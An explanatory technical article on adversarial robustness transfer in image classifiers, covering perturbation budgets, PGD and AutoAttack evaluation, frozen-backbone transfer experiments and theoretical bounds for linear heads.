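# Do adversarially trained backbones pass their robustness on to new tasks, and how much adversarial training does that take?

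## What are a robust backbone and robustness transfer?

A modern image classifier usually has two parts. The backbone, which holds nearly all the weights, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The head, which is much smaller, turns the features into a label. Engineers often train a backbone once on a large dataset (the source task) and then reuse it for another problem with less data (the target task). This is called transfer learning.

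A robust backbone is hard to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the input because of how it was trained on the source task. Robustness transfer is the share of that resistance that carries over to the target task. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) knew of no earlier in-depth study of the subject when they wrote *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

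An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model gets it wrong. In a much-reproduced illustration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph. GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, then changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon" (labels as given in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). The pattern moved each pixel value by 0.007 on the network's own scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record and is too small for a person to see.

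Random noise of that size would have had almost no effect on the output, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. Goodfellow and his co-authors computed whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is), then changed all the pixels at once in the direction that increased it. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε in this way shifts the output by ε·m·n. An image has so many inputs that even a tiny ε can shift the output substantially.

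The limit on the change is the perturbation budget, also written ε, and its meaning depends on how the change is measured. Under the L∞ norm, the budget caps the change to any single pixel value. Under the L2 norm, it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the summed squares. These are quite different restrictions. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a change of L2 length 1.74, over three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. But an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 could change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times as much as an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

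*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust models, fixed the budgets that much of the literature uses: 8/255 (L∞) and 0.5 (L2) for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 (L∞) for ImageNet. It took these values from earlier work, which had chosen them so that changes within the budget should not alter an image's true label.

### Adversarial training

The most dependable defence so far is to train on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

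$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause on a given image. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to standard training.

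For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly at any useful scale, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves the perturbation in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x^{t},\,y)\big)$$

At each step, the trainer runs the current image forward through the network, computes the loss, and runs the calculation backward to get the gradient, which is the slope of the loss at every pixel. Under an L∞ budget, the trainer keeps only the sign of each slope and shifts each pixel by a fixed amount α in that direction. If the resulting image is outside the budget, the projection Π moves it to the nearest permitted point, which for L∞ means clipping each pixel's total change to the budget (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020, *Fast is better than free*).

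For CIFAR-10, Mądry and his co-authors used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, starting from a random point inside the budget. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100, so it may range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and its gradient points upward, the first step moves it to 107. The second would move it to 109, but the projection brings it back to 108, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. After the seventh step, the trainer uses the altered image for an ordinary update of the weights and then discards it. The weights will have changed by the next time the trainer uses the same photograph, so it has to be attacked again. Researchers call a seven-step attack PGD-7 and a k-step attack PGD-k. The one-step method behind the panda picture is called the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM.

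Theory only partly justifies updating the weights on approximate worst cases. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, applies when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, but neither condition holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead. The training loss on adversarial examples fell steadily, and 100,000 random restarts of PGD on the same image ended at very similar loss values. They took this similarity as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would seldom find much higher losses.

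### What a robust accuracy figure measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing the exact value is intractable in general (for the norms used here, it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks), so evaluators run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples, the published figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and how close it is to the true value depends on the attack.

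A robust accuracy figure means little without the norm, budget and attack used to measure it. One CIFAR-10 network from the 2017 paper by Mądry's group had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but at an L∞ budget of 8/255 its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The budget matters at least as much as the attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a classifier called JEM-0 with a single suite of attacks and measured a robust accuracy of 6.36% at 8/255 and 42.55% at 4/255.

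A weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. Suppose someone multiplies a classifier's final scores, its logits, by 1,000. Their order doesn't change, so the classifier makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples. But the probability of the chosen class now rounds to 1, which makes the usual cross-entropy loss flat and the computed gradient exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to step in, so the attack fails and the evaluator counts the image as safe. Croce and Hein found a similar problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% clean accuracy. Their improved version of PGD, run on the cross-entropy loss, only reduced accuracy to 79.67%, while their full suite of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

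That suite is AutoAttack. It has four parts:

- a version of PGD that sets its own step size, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far;
- the same algorithm with a loss that rescaling the logits cannot flatten;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and searches by random changes.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks in the suite, and the evaluator has no settings to tune. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published deterministic models and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Robust accuracy fell only 3 points for a model trained by the Mądry method, from 47.04% to 44.04%, but fell from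 66.9% to 26.93% for another defence.

The RobustBench leaderboard adopted AutoAttack as its standard test, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark, citing its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Its result is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, so Croce and colleagues also invite attacks tailored to particular models and exclude some kinds of classifier from the leaderboard, such as those with random outputs. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors catch almost all of the resulting images. That seems a fair objection if the changes are meant to represent real attacks, but it matters less for comparing two backbones under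 the same test, which is the main use of the numbers here.

### Two ways of reusing a backbone

In frozen-backbone transfer the engineer keeps the backbone's pretrained weights θ* fixed and trains only a new head, with weights w:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L\big(h_w(z(x,\theta^{*})),\,y\big)\big]$$

The backbone, z, turns an image into features, and the head, h, turns those features into a label. The head is often a single linear layer. For ResNet-50, a common image network with 2,048 features, and a target task with 100 classes, the head has about 205,000 weights (2,048 × 100). In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) call it fixed-feature transfer when only the head is trained on the new task and the backbone stays unchanged.

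Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and updates all of them, including the backbone's, on the target task. It takes more compute than freezing the backbone and often gives better clean accuracy. It can also reduce the backbone's robustness, because the loss for fine-tuning on unperturbed images has no term for preserving it.

In the robustness test, a white-box attacker knows both the backbone and the head and computes gradients through the whole model. If the engineer used adversarial examples when training on the target task, some of the final robust accuracy may come from them rather than from the backbone. Shafahi and colleagues trained only on clean target images for this reason. The natural comparison is a backbone from standard training, which usually has very low robust accuracy. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in their paper had 95.01% accuracy on clean images and 0.00%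 under PGD-20.

### Two other things called transfer

Researchers also use "transfer" to describe attacks. An adversarial example transfers when an image made to fool one model also fools another. Mądry and colleagues measured this on the CIFAR-10 network described above. Its accuracy was 50.0% against PGD-7 examples made with its own gradients, 64.2% against examples made on an independent, adversarially trained copy, and 86.0% against examples made on a copy with standard training. Attacks made on other copies were therefore weaker, though those from the adversarially trained copy still lowered accuracy considerably. Attackers can exploit this kind of transfer when models share a backbone. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) considers an attacker who downloads a public encoder (another word for a backbone) and uses it to make images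 that fool the models other people have built on it, even after fine-tuning.

Robustness transfer is also easy to confuse with clean accuracy on new tasks. When Salman and colleagues ask whether robust models "transfer better", they mean whether a robust backbone leads to more correct answers on ordinary images. In their CIFAR-10 test with frozen backbones, the robust backbone reached 95.50% accuracy and the standard one 81.29%. The test included no attacks, so it did not measure robustness transfer, and a backbone could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

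### The price of attacking every image

Every PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore estimate that training with k steps takes roughly k + 1 times as much computation as standard training. On CIFAR-10, they report 780 minutes for standard training of one network and 5,418 minutes with PGD-7. For ImageNet, they cite a group that used 128 high-end graphics processors. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a leading CIFAR-10 model that took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, even though CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide.

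Faster attacks reduce the compute that adversarial training needs. The "free" method in the 2019 paper uses the gradients from each weight update to adjust the perturbation as well, and it matched PGD-7 training on CIFAR-10 in 785 minutes. Wong and colleagues returned to the single FGSM step and found that it worked with a random starting point, with each epoch taking about as much compute as two standard epochs. Without the random start, their network reached 85.18% accuracy on clean images but 0.00% under PGD. Both methods still attack every training image, which takes a lot of compute on a pretraining set of many millions.

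Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, argues for "robust foundation models": a large developer would do the adversarial pretraining once, and everyone else would adapt the result with little compute instead of repeating adversarial training for each task. Kumano proves that this can work, but only for a simplified transformer on idealised data. That transformer adapts from examples in its prompt and gets no new head. The evidence for image backbones is experimental, and most of it comes from backbones trained with attacks on every image in the source dataset. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, point out that researchers had generally not checked whether good transfer requires this, although each image left unattacked saves the computation of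 its PGD steps.

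## Is robustness kept when only a new classifier is trained on a frozen backbone?

A frozen robust backbone passes on part of its robustness when a new head is trained on clean images. The resulting classifier withstands some attacks that reduce the same head on a standard backbone to almost zero accuracy, but it is usually much less robust than a network trained on adversarial examples for the target task. Shafahi and colleagues ran the first direct tests in 2019. They began by identifying which layers a robust network's robustness depends on.

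### Retraining a robust network from the output end

The experiments used two adversarially trained networks of the same design, a Wide ResNet divided into 17 blocks. One was the 2017 CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group. The other was trained for the experiments, with the same settings, on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 network had 59.87% clean accuracy and 22.76% robust accuracy under PGD-20. The L∞ budget was 8/255 throughout.

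The researchers took an adversarially trained network, replaced the weights of its last block with random values, and retrained only that block on clean images for 20,000 steps. They repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on until they were retraining the whole network, and attacked each resulting network with PGD-20.

Shafahi and his co-authors found that retraining only the final layers on clean images did not reduce robustness. With a new final layer and a new normalization block just before it, robust accuracy rose slightly above that of the original network. As they retrained more blocks, robust accuracy suddenly dropped. They concluded that a network's robustness comes mainly from its deep features, and that a head trained on clean images can use those features without making them less robust.

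The experiment supports that conclusion only for the original task, because the backbone had already trained on attacked versions of the same images with the same labels. It also doesn't show which blocks provide the robustness, since each run retrained everything from some point up to the output. Late blocks trained on clean images can learn to react to small changes that the earlier blocks let through. So keeping the robustness requires freezing the network nearly up to the output, but the early blocks may contribute as much as the late ones.

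### Moving to another dataset

To test transfer to a different target dataset, Shafahi and colleagues froze every layer except the last, then trained a new last layer on clean images from the target dataset. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-20, in per cent. The last column gives the robust accuracy of a network adversarially trained from scratch on the target dataset.

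| Source → target | L∞ budget | Standard backbone | Robust backbone | Adversarial training on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.05 / 0.00 | 72.05 / 17.70 | 45.84 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.66 / 0.00 | 41.59 / 11.63 | 22.76 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.49 / 0.01 | 88.33 / 22.66 | 53.11 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.84 / 0.05 | 68.88 / 15.21 | 29.54 |

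The gap between the two kinds of backbone is clear in every row. Neither head was trained on adversarial examples, so the difference must come from the robust backbone. But even with that backbone, robust accuracy is only 39% to 51% of what adversarial training on the target achieves. From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the transferred classifier remains correct under attack on about a quarter of the images it gets right when they are clean (17.70 out of 72.05). The network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 remains correct on more than half (45.84 out of 87.25), and its clean accuracy is also 15 points higher.

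For the ImageNet rows, they trained a ResNet-50 with the "free" method at a budget of 5/255, because robust ImageNet networks don't withstand budgets as large as those used for CIFAR. This ResNet-50 had 59.05% clean accuracy and about 27% robust accuracy on ImageNet. They enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels to suit this backbone, and did the same for the comparison networks they trained from scratch. Using the robust backbone instead of the standard one lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about 2 points, compared with 11 points when the source was CIFAR-100.

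They remark that the CIFAR-10 classifier keeps most of the source network's 27% robust accuracy. That seems generous, since the source network had to choose among 1,000 classes and the new one among 10. A more useful comparison is with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself, which gives 53.11%. The results also don't show that ImageNet is a better source for CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-100 is, because the 22.66% from ImageNet is for a budget of 5/255 and the 17.70% from CIFAR-100 is for 8/255.

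### Splitting CIFAR-100 in half

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have different classes and different numbers of classes. To match source and target more closely, the same researchers randomly split CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes. They trained a backbone adversarially on one set, froze it, and trained a new last layer on clean images from the other. They also trained a new last layer on the original 50 classes.

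Clean accuracy was 64.96% on the original classes and 58.48% on the new ones, and robust accuracy was 25.16% and 15.86%. The averages are 61.72% clean and 20.51% robust, compared with 59.87% and 22.76% for the network trained adversarially on all 100 classes. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the transferred classifier's accuracy "matches" that of the adversarially trained one, although no adversarial training took place in the target domain.

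The numbers are close, with clean accuracy 1.85 points higher and robust accuracy 2.25 points lower. But the comparison favours the transferred classifiers. Each chooses among 50 classes, while the full network chooses among 100, which gives an attacker about twice as many wrong answers to aim for. Using the pair on all of CIFAR-100 would require knowing in advance which half of the classes each picture belonged to. Also, one of the two averaged results involves no transfer, because the backbone had already been adversarially trained on those classes.

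A fairer comparison is between the two halves of the classes. Since the split was random, they should be about equally hard, so the 25.16% on the original classes is a reasonable estimate of what adversarial training on the other 50 would have achieved. The frozen backbone reached 15.86% on those 50, or 63% of that estimate. This is a higher share than in any of the transfers between datasets, which fits the researchers' view that robustness transfers better between similar tasks, though it comes from a single split. "Matches" is still too strong a word, because the result on the new classes is more than a third below the estimate.

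### A larger head and a false sign of robustness

A single linear layer on top of the robust ImageNet backbone could fit only 88.84% of the CIFAR-100 training images, so Shafahi and colleagues tested whether a more powerful head would do better by adding hidden layers of 2,048 units each. One hidden layer was enough to fit every training image, but accuracy on new images didn't improve, and further layers sometimes lowered it slightly through overfitting.

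Robust accuracy under PGD-20, however, rose with the number of hidden layers in the head. Even on the standard backbone, it rose from 0.00% with no hidden layer to 0.03% with one, 0.09% with two, 0.31% with three and 6.61% with five. This was suspicious, because neither the backbone nor the head had been trained on adversarial examples.

The likely cause is the same numerical failure as with the multiplied logits, since a head that fits its training data perfectly becomes extremely confident. So they switched to the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack. Its loss compares the correct class's logit with the highest logit among the other classes, without converting them to probabilities, so it doesn't go flat as the cross-entropy loss does. With 20 steps of CW, the standard backbone's 6.61% fell to 0.00%. The classifiers on the robust backbone kept their robustness, however many hidden layers they had.

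This check rules out the most obvious way the frozen-backbone result could have been an artefact. Adding several new layers trained on clean images did not harm robustness, although retraining several consecutive blocks on clean images destroyed it in the block-retraining experiment. The difference may be that the new layers were added on top of a complete set of robust features, while the retrained blocks replaced some of the layers that produced those features.

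### When there are few target images

Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and transfer learning is most common where data is short. Shafahi and colleagues therefore varied the number of CIFAR-100 training images per class and compared three methods:

- adversarial training on the target images from scratch;
- fine-tuning the robust ImageNet network on adversarial examples made from the target images;
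- freezing that network's backbone and training a new last layer on clean target images.

With very few images per class, the frozen backbone had the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy under PGD-20. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning had higher robust accuracy, but the frozen backbone still had higher clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the frozen backbone again had the best average of clean and robust accuracy when data was scarce, and adversarial fine-tuning had the best average when there was more data. Training from scratch had lower clean and robust accuracy than fine-tuning.

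Averaging clean and robust accuracy is a debatable way to pick a winner, since it weights them equally, but the CIFAR-100 result at the smallest sizes doesn't depend on the average. It isn't clear how much of the network the adversarial fine-tuning updated. The paper's appendix describes training only the last layer on attacked images. If so, both methods froze the backbone, and the comparison tests only whether to attack the images used to train the last layer. Either way, training on clean images with a frozen backbone took about a third of the compute, because the alternative needed a three-step attack on every image.

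### Do vision transformers behave the same way?

The 2019 experiments used convolutional networks, which many engineers have since replaced with transformers. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) repeated the frozen-backbone test on two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*. Both had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The new tasks were CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, and the attack was PGD-10 at 8/255, twice the pretraining budget. They also trained a second set of heads on adversarial examples, with the backbone still frozen. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

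| Backbone and target | Head trained on clean images | Head trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 89.57 / 19.87 | 84.42 / 35.81 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 90.33 / 21.91 | 84.16 / 37.30 |
| ViT-B, Caltech-256 | 82.85 / 32.72 | 79.35 / 48.22 |
| Swin-B, Caltech-256 | 85.01 / 47.10 | 81.79 / 54.47 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are close to those from 2019. A clean-trained head on Swin-B reaches 21.91%, about 37% of the 59.12% that Hua et al. measured after fine-tuning the whole network on adversarial examples. But on Caltech-256, the same kind of head reaches 47.10%, almost as high as the 49.13% from adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network.

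There are two plausible reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Caltech-256's photographs resemble ImageNet's much more than CIFAR-10's small pictures do, so the frozen features suit them better. Caltech-256 also has far fewer training images, only 57 per class, and Shafahi and colleagues found that the frozen backbone did best when there were few images per class.

Hua and colleagues favour the explanation based on features. They compared frozen backbones with full fine-tuning across 51 trained models and five datasets, measuring clean accuracy when both used clean images and robust accuracy when both used adversarial examples. The results of the two comparisons had a correlation of 0.896. An engineer could therefore roughly predict how well a frozen robust backbone will do on a new task, without running any attacks, by checking whether it does about as well as full fine-tuning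 on clean images. The correlation is probably less certain than it looks, because its data points are pairs of models and many pairs share a model.

Training the head on adversarial examples improved robustness in all four cases. Hua and colleagues stress that it contributed only 13% of the final robustness, but that figure is for Swin-B on Caltech-256, the most favourable of the four cases. On CIFAR-10 it contributed over 40%.

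Adversarially training the head is also slow, even though the head is tiny, because the attack still has to go through the whole backbone. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) trained a head on a frozen Swin transformer for Caltech-256, which took 0.71 hours on clean images and 11.98 hours with PGD-7. Replacing PGD-7 with the single-step FGSM attack cut the time to about 2.3 hours and lowered robust accuracy by only 1.1 points. In their view, early work showed that "some robustness" survives without adversarial training on the target data, but high robustness still requires it.

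However, training the head on adversarial examples doesn't make up for a standard backbone. When Hua and colleagues did this with frozen standard backbones, robust accuracy never exceeded 1.62% on CIFAR-10 or Caltech-256. A larger pretraining set didn't help. With CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of captioned images from the web, robust accuracy was 0.00% on CIFAR-10 and 0.54% on Caltech-256. Kumano proves a similar limit for idealised transformers, which cannot reach optimal robustness after standard pretraining, even with unlimited pretraining tasks.

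A linear head seems to inherit its backbone's weaknesses. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared ResNet backbones pretrained with and without labels, and found that those most vulnerable on ImageNet also tended to be the most vulnerable with a new linear head. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves bounds that make this link precise.

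### Results under AutoAttack

All the robust accuracies above come from PGD or CW, and AutoAttack usually gives lower ones. Hua and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the Swin-B heads they had trained on adversarial examples. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 26.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.30% under PGD-10, and 30.9% on Stanford Dogs, a dog-breed photo dataset, compared with 45.45%. The frozen backbone still provided substantial robustness, but considerably less than was measured under PGD-10.

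The Stanford Dogs results also show how much the perturbation budget in pretraining matters. At 4/255, the budget used to train the backbone, the frozen backbone reached 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than any of the five methods that also updated or added weights inside the backbone. At 8/255, it fell behind four of the five. According to the researchers, a frozen backbone can pass on only the robustness it acquired in pretraining, whereas the other methods can acquire more from adversarial examples of the target images.

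The broadest recent comparison is *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which covers 40 pretrained backbones on six small datasets. Its tests include clean images, ordinary damage such as blur, and AutoAttack under the L∞, L2 and L1 norms (L1 limits the sum of all the pixel changes). Only five of the backbones were adversarially pretrained, but such backbones took the top three places when the backbone stayed frozen.

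Their scores were not high. The winner averaged about 30% accuracy over all the tests, while the best fully fine-tuned network, which had started from standard pretraining, averaged 66%. The ranking also gives more weight to consistent placings than to total accuracy. For example, a standard Swin transformer had a slightly higher total than the robust backbone in third place. Because the scores combine clean, corrupted and attacked images, they don't show accuracy under AutoAttack alone.

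So one part of the pattern holds under AutoAttack, namely that robust backbones are the best choice for freezing. The evidence is thinner for the original 2019 set-up, because both studies trained their heads on adversarial examples and neither used AutoAttack to test a clean-trained head on an adversarially trained backbone. If AutoAttack lowered the PGD results for clean-trained heads in the same proportion as it did for Hua's other heads on CIFAR-10, the 21.91% for Swin-B would fall to about 16%. This extrapolation gives only a rough idea of how far the PGD figures may be too high.

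### An apparent exception

Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, ran AutoAttack on clean-trained heads, but their backbone was a diffusion model with no adversarial training. Diffusion models learn to generate images by removing noise from them. To classify an image, they added a set amount of random noise, passed it through the frozen network and fed the features from one block to a small head. On CIFAR-10, one version had 81% clean accuracy and 46% accuracy under AutoAttack. If these results are correct, a frozen backbone can provide considerable robustness without adversarial training.

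Their own results give reason for doubt. AutoAttack includes the self-adjusting version of PGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should never be higher than under that attack alone, yet this classifier scored 46% under AutoAttack and 33.4% under self-adjusting PGD. Another version, with a linear head, scored slightly higher under PGD-10 than on clean images, but only 5% under AutoAttack.

Random noise probably inflated the classifier's 46% robust accuracy. The classifier draws new noise each time it processes an image, so a gradient computed for one draw can mislead the attacker on the next. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that the classifier's robust accuracy fell to 17.3% under a simple attack that averages over the noise. Features from a different diffusion model, tested with fixed noise, also needed robust training before they could compete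 with those of adversarially trained networks. The 17.3% is still well above the near-zero scores of standard classifiers, but a stronger attack might lower it further.

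## Why would a robust representation protect a task it was never trained on?

A head's only input is the features that the backbone computes from an image. If no permitted change to the image can move those features far, then none can change the head's output much, whatever labels the head has learned to predict. This is the simplest reason to expect robustness to transfer, and for a linear head it can be shown in one line of algebra.

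### The bound for a linear head

Consider a head that separates two classes. It multiplies the features z(x) by a weight vector w, and the sign of the resulting score, w·z(x), decides the class. Suppose no perturbation δ within the budget can move the features of this image by more than a distance r. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|w\cdot z(x+\delta)-w\cdot z(x)|\ \le\ \|w\|\,r$$

If ‖w‖ = 2 and r = 0.3, an attacker can change the score by at most 0.6. An image with a score of 0.8 therefore keeps a score of at least 0.2, so no attack within the budget can change its class. If r = 5, the limit is 10, and the inequality no longer guarantees that the class stays the same. The attack could still fail, because the score falls by the full ‖w‖r only when the features move directly against w.

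For a given image, r depends only on the backbone. The head contributes w and the margin, which is the score's distance from the point where the class would change, and it can learn both from clean images. So if r is small on target images, training the head doesn't require adversarial examples for the target task. Adversarial training on the source task makes a small r on target images plausible but doesn't guarantee it, since all the attacked images came from the source task.

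With more than two classes, the head has one weight vector per class, and the class with the highest score wins. To turn class y into class j, an attacker has to close the gap between their scores f_y and f_j, and that gap depends on the features through the difference between the two weight vectors. Nern and colleagues prove that the predicted class cannot change as long as

$$r\ \le\ \min_{j\neq y}\ \frac{f_y-f_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|}$$

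Suppose the correct class scores 3.0 and two others score 2.0 and 1.5. If the correct class's weight vector differs from the runner-up's by a length of 1, an attacker has to move the features by at least 1.0 to make the runner-up win. If it differs from the third class's by a length of 3, a shift of 0.5 could be enough to make the third class win. The image is therefore safe only against shifts smaller than 0.5, and the class with the lowest score sets that limit.

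### A bound on the loss for any target task

The same researchers also limit how much the average loss on a task can rise under attack. For n images drawn independently from the task, their theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − η,

$$L_{\text{adv}}-L_{\text{clean}}\ \le\ C\,\|W\|\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|z(x_i+\delta)-z(x_i)\|\;+\;M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2n}}$$

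The average in the middle is the backbone's adversarial sensitivity score, the mean of r over the images. C limits how fast the loss can change as the class scores change. For cross-entropy, C is 2, because if every class score moves by at most t, the correct class's score changes the loss by at most t, and the term that combines all the scores changes it by at most t more. When the change in scores is measured this way, by the largest move in any one of them, ‖W‖ is the length of the longest weight vector in the head. The last term accounts for using only a sample of images. With 10,000 images and η = 5%, it is about 0.014 times M, the largest possible loss.

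The proof assumes that the loss is bounded and changes at a limited rate. It also assumes that the head does not depend on the sampled images, so those images should not come from the head's training data. It makes no assumption about the backbone's pretraining. Nern and colleagues describe the bound as independent of any downstream task, in that the inequality holds for every task and the sensitivity score needs no labels. But the target task still affects the bound through the images used to compute the score and the head's weights. The theorem also limits only the rise in loss, so a backbone that gave every image identical features would have a perfect sensitivity score of zero and still be useless.

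### How tight are the bounds?

To test the theorems, Nern and colleagues took two robust backbones from RobustBench, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet, and trained linear heads on them with clean images. The target tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene). They attacked with PGD-20 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 backbone and only 1/255 for the ImageNet one. In the table, the scaled loss gap is the rise in loss under attack divided by C‖W‖, so under the theorem it can be no larger than the sensitivity score. The last column gives the share of images that meet the single-image criterion.

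| Source → target | Sensitivity score | Scaled loss gap | Clean / robust accuracy (%) | Images meeting the criterion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.09 | 84 / 56.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.08 | 78.5 / 56.8 | 26.3 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 1.11 | 92 / 16 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 2.33 | 87 / 0 | 0 |
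| ImageNet → Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.05 | 91.2 / 85.3 | 56.2 |

The bound holds in every row but is very loose, with the score 12 to 55 times the measured gap. The criterion for single images is loose too. Every image that met it withstood the attack, but so did many that didn't. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 backbone, 42.2% of images withstood the attack but only 13.4% met the criterion. One reason is that the inequality assumes the features move in the worst direction, whereas the attack that moves them furthest may not push them towards any other class. The percentages in the last column don't certify robustness, because the researchers estimated r with PGD, which can miss the largest shift.

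All six rows use robust backbones, so they don't show what difference adversarial pretraining makes. A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix compares it with standard pretraining and no training. Nern and colleagues trained a small network to predict the orientation of simple computer-drawn shapes, then trained linear heads on its features to predict scale, orientation and position. Under an L∞ attack at 16/255, the sensitivity score was 2.29 after adversarial pretraining, 23.80 after standard pretraining and 29.25 for an untrained network. The scaled loss gaps ranged from 0.02 to 0.10 with the adversarially trained network and from 1.20 to 3.32 with the standard one. The smallest gaps were for position, which the pretraining task did not involve. These results come close to demonstrating the argument directly, though only on very simple images.

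An engineer can compute the sensitivity score before labelling any target images, so it could warn early that robustness may not transfer. The ImageNet backbone scored 1.27 on ImageNet and 2.75 on Intel Image, where nearly all its accuracy survived the attack. It scored 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, where little or none survived. Nern and colleagues attribute this to the difference between ImageNet's photographs and small pictures enlarged to the same size. That can hardly be the whole explanation, since Shafahi and colleagues, using a different ImageNet backbone, kept more robustness on enlarged CIFAR-10 images at five times the attack budget.

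The score is only a rough guide. The CIFAR-100 backbone scored twice as high on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, yet the Fashion-MNIST classifier kept a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack (67%, compared with 60% for CIFAR-10). The score also can't be used to rank different backbones, because it depends on the scale of their features.

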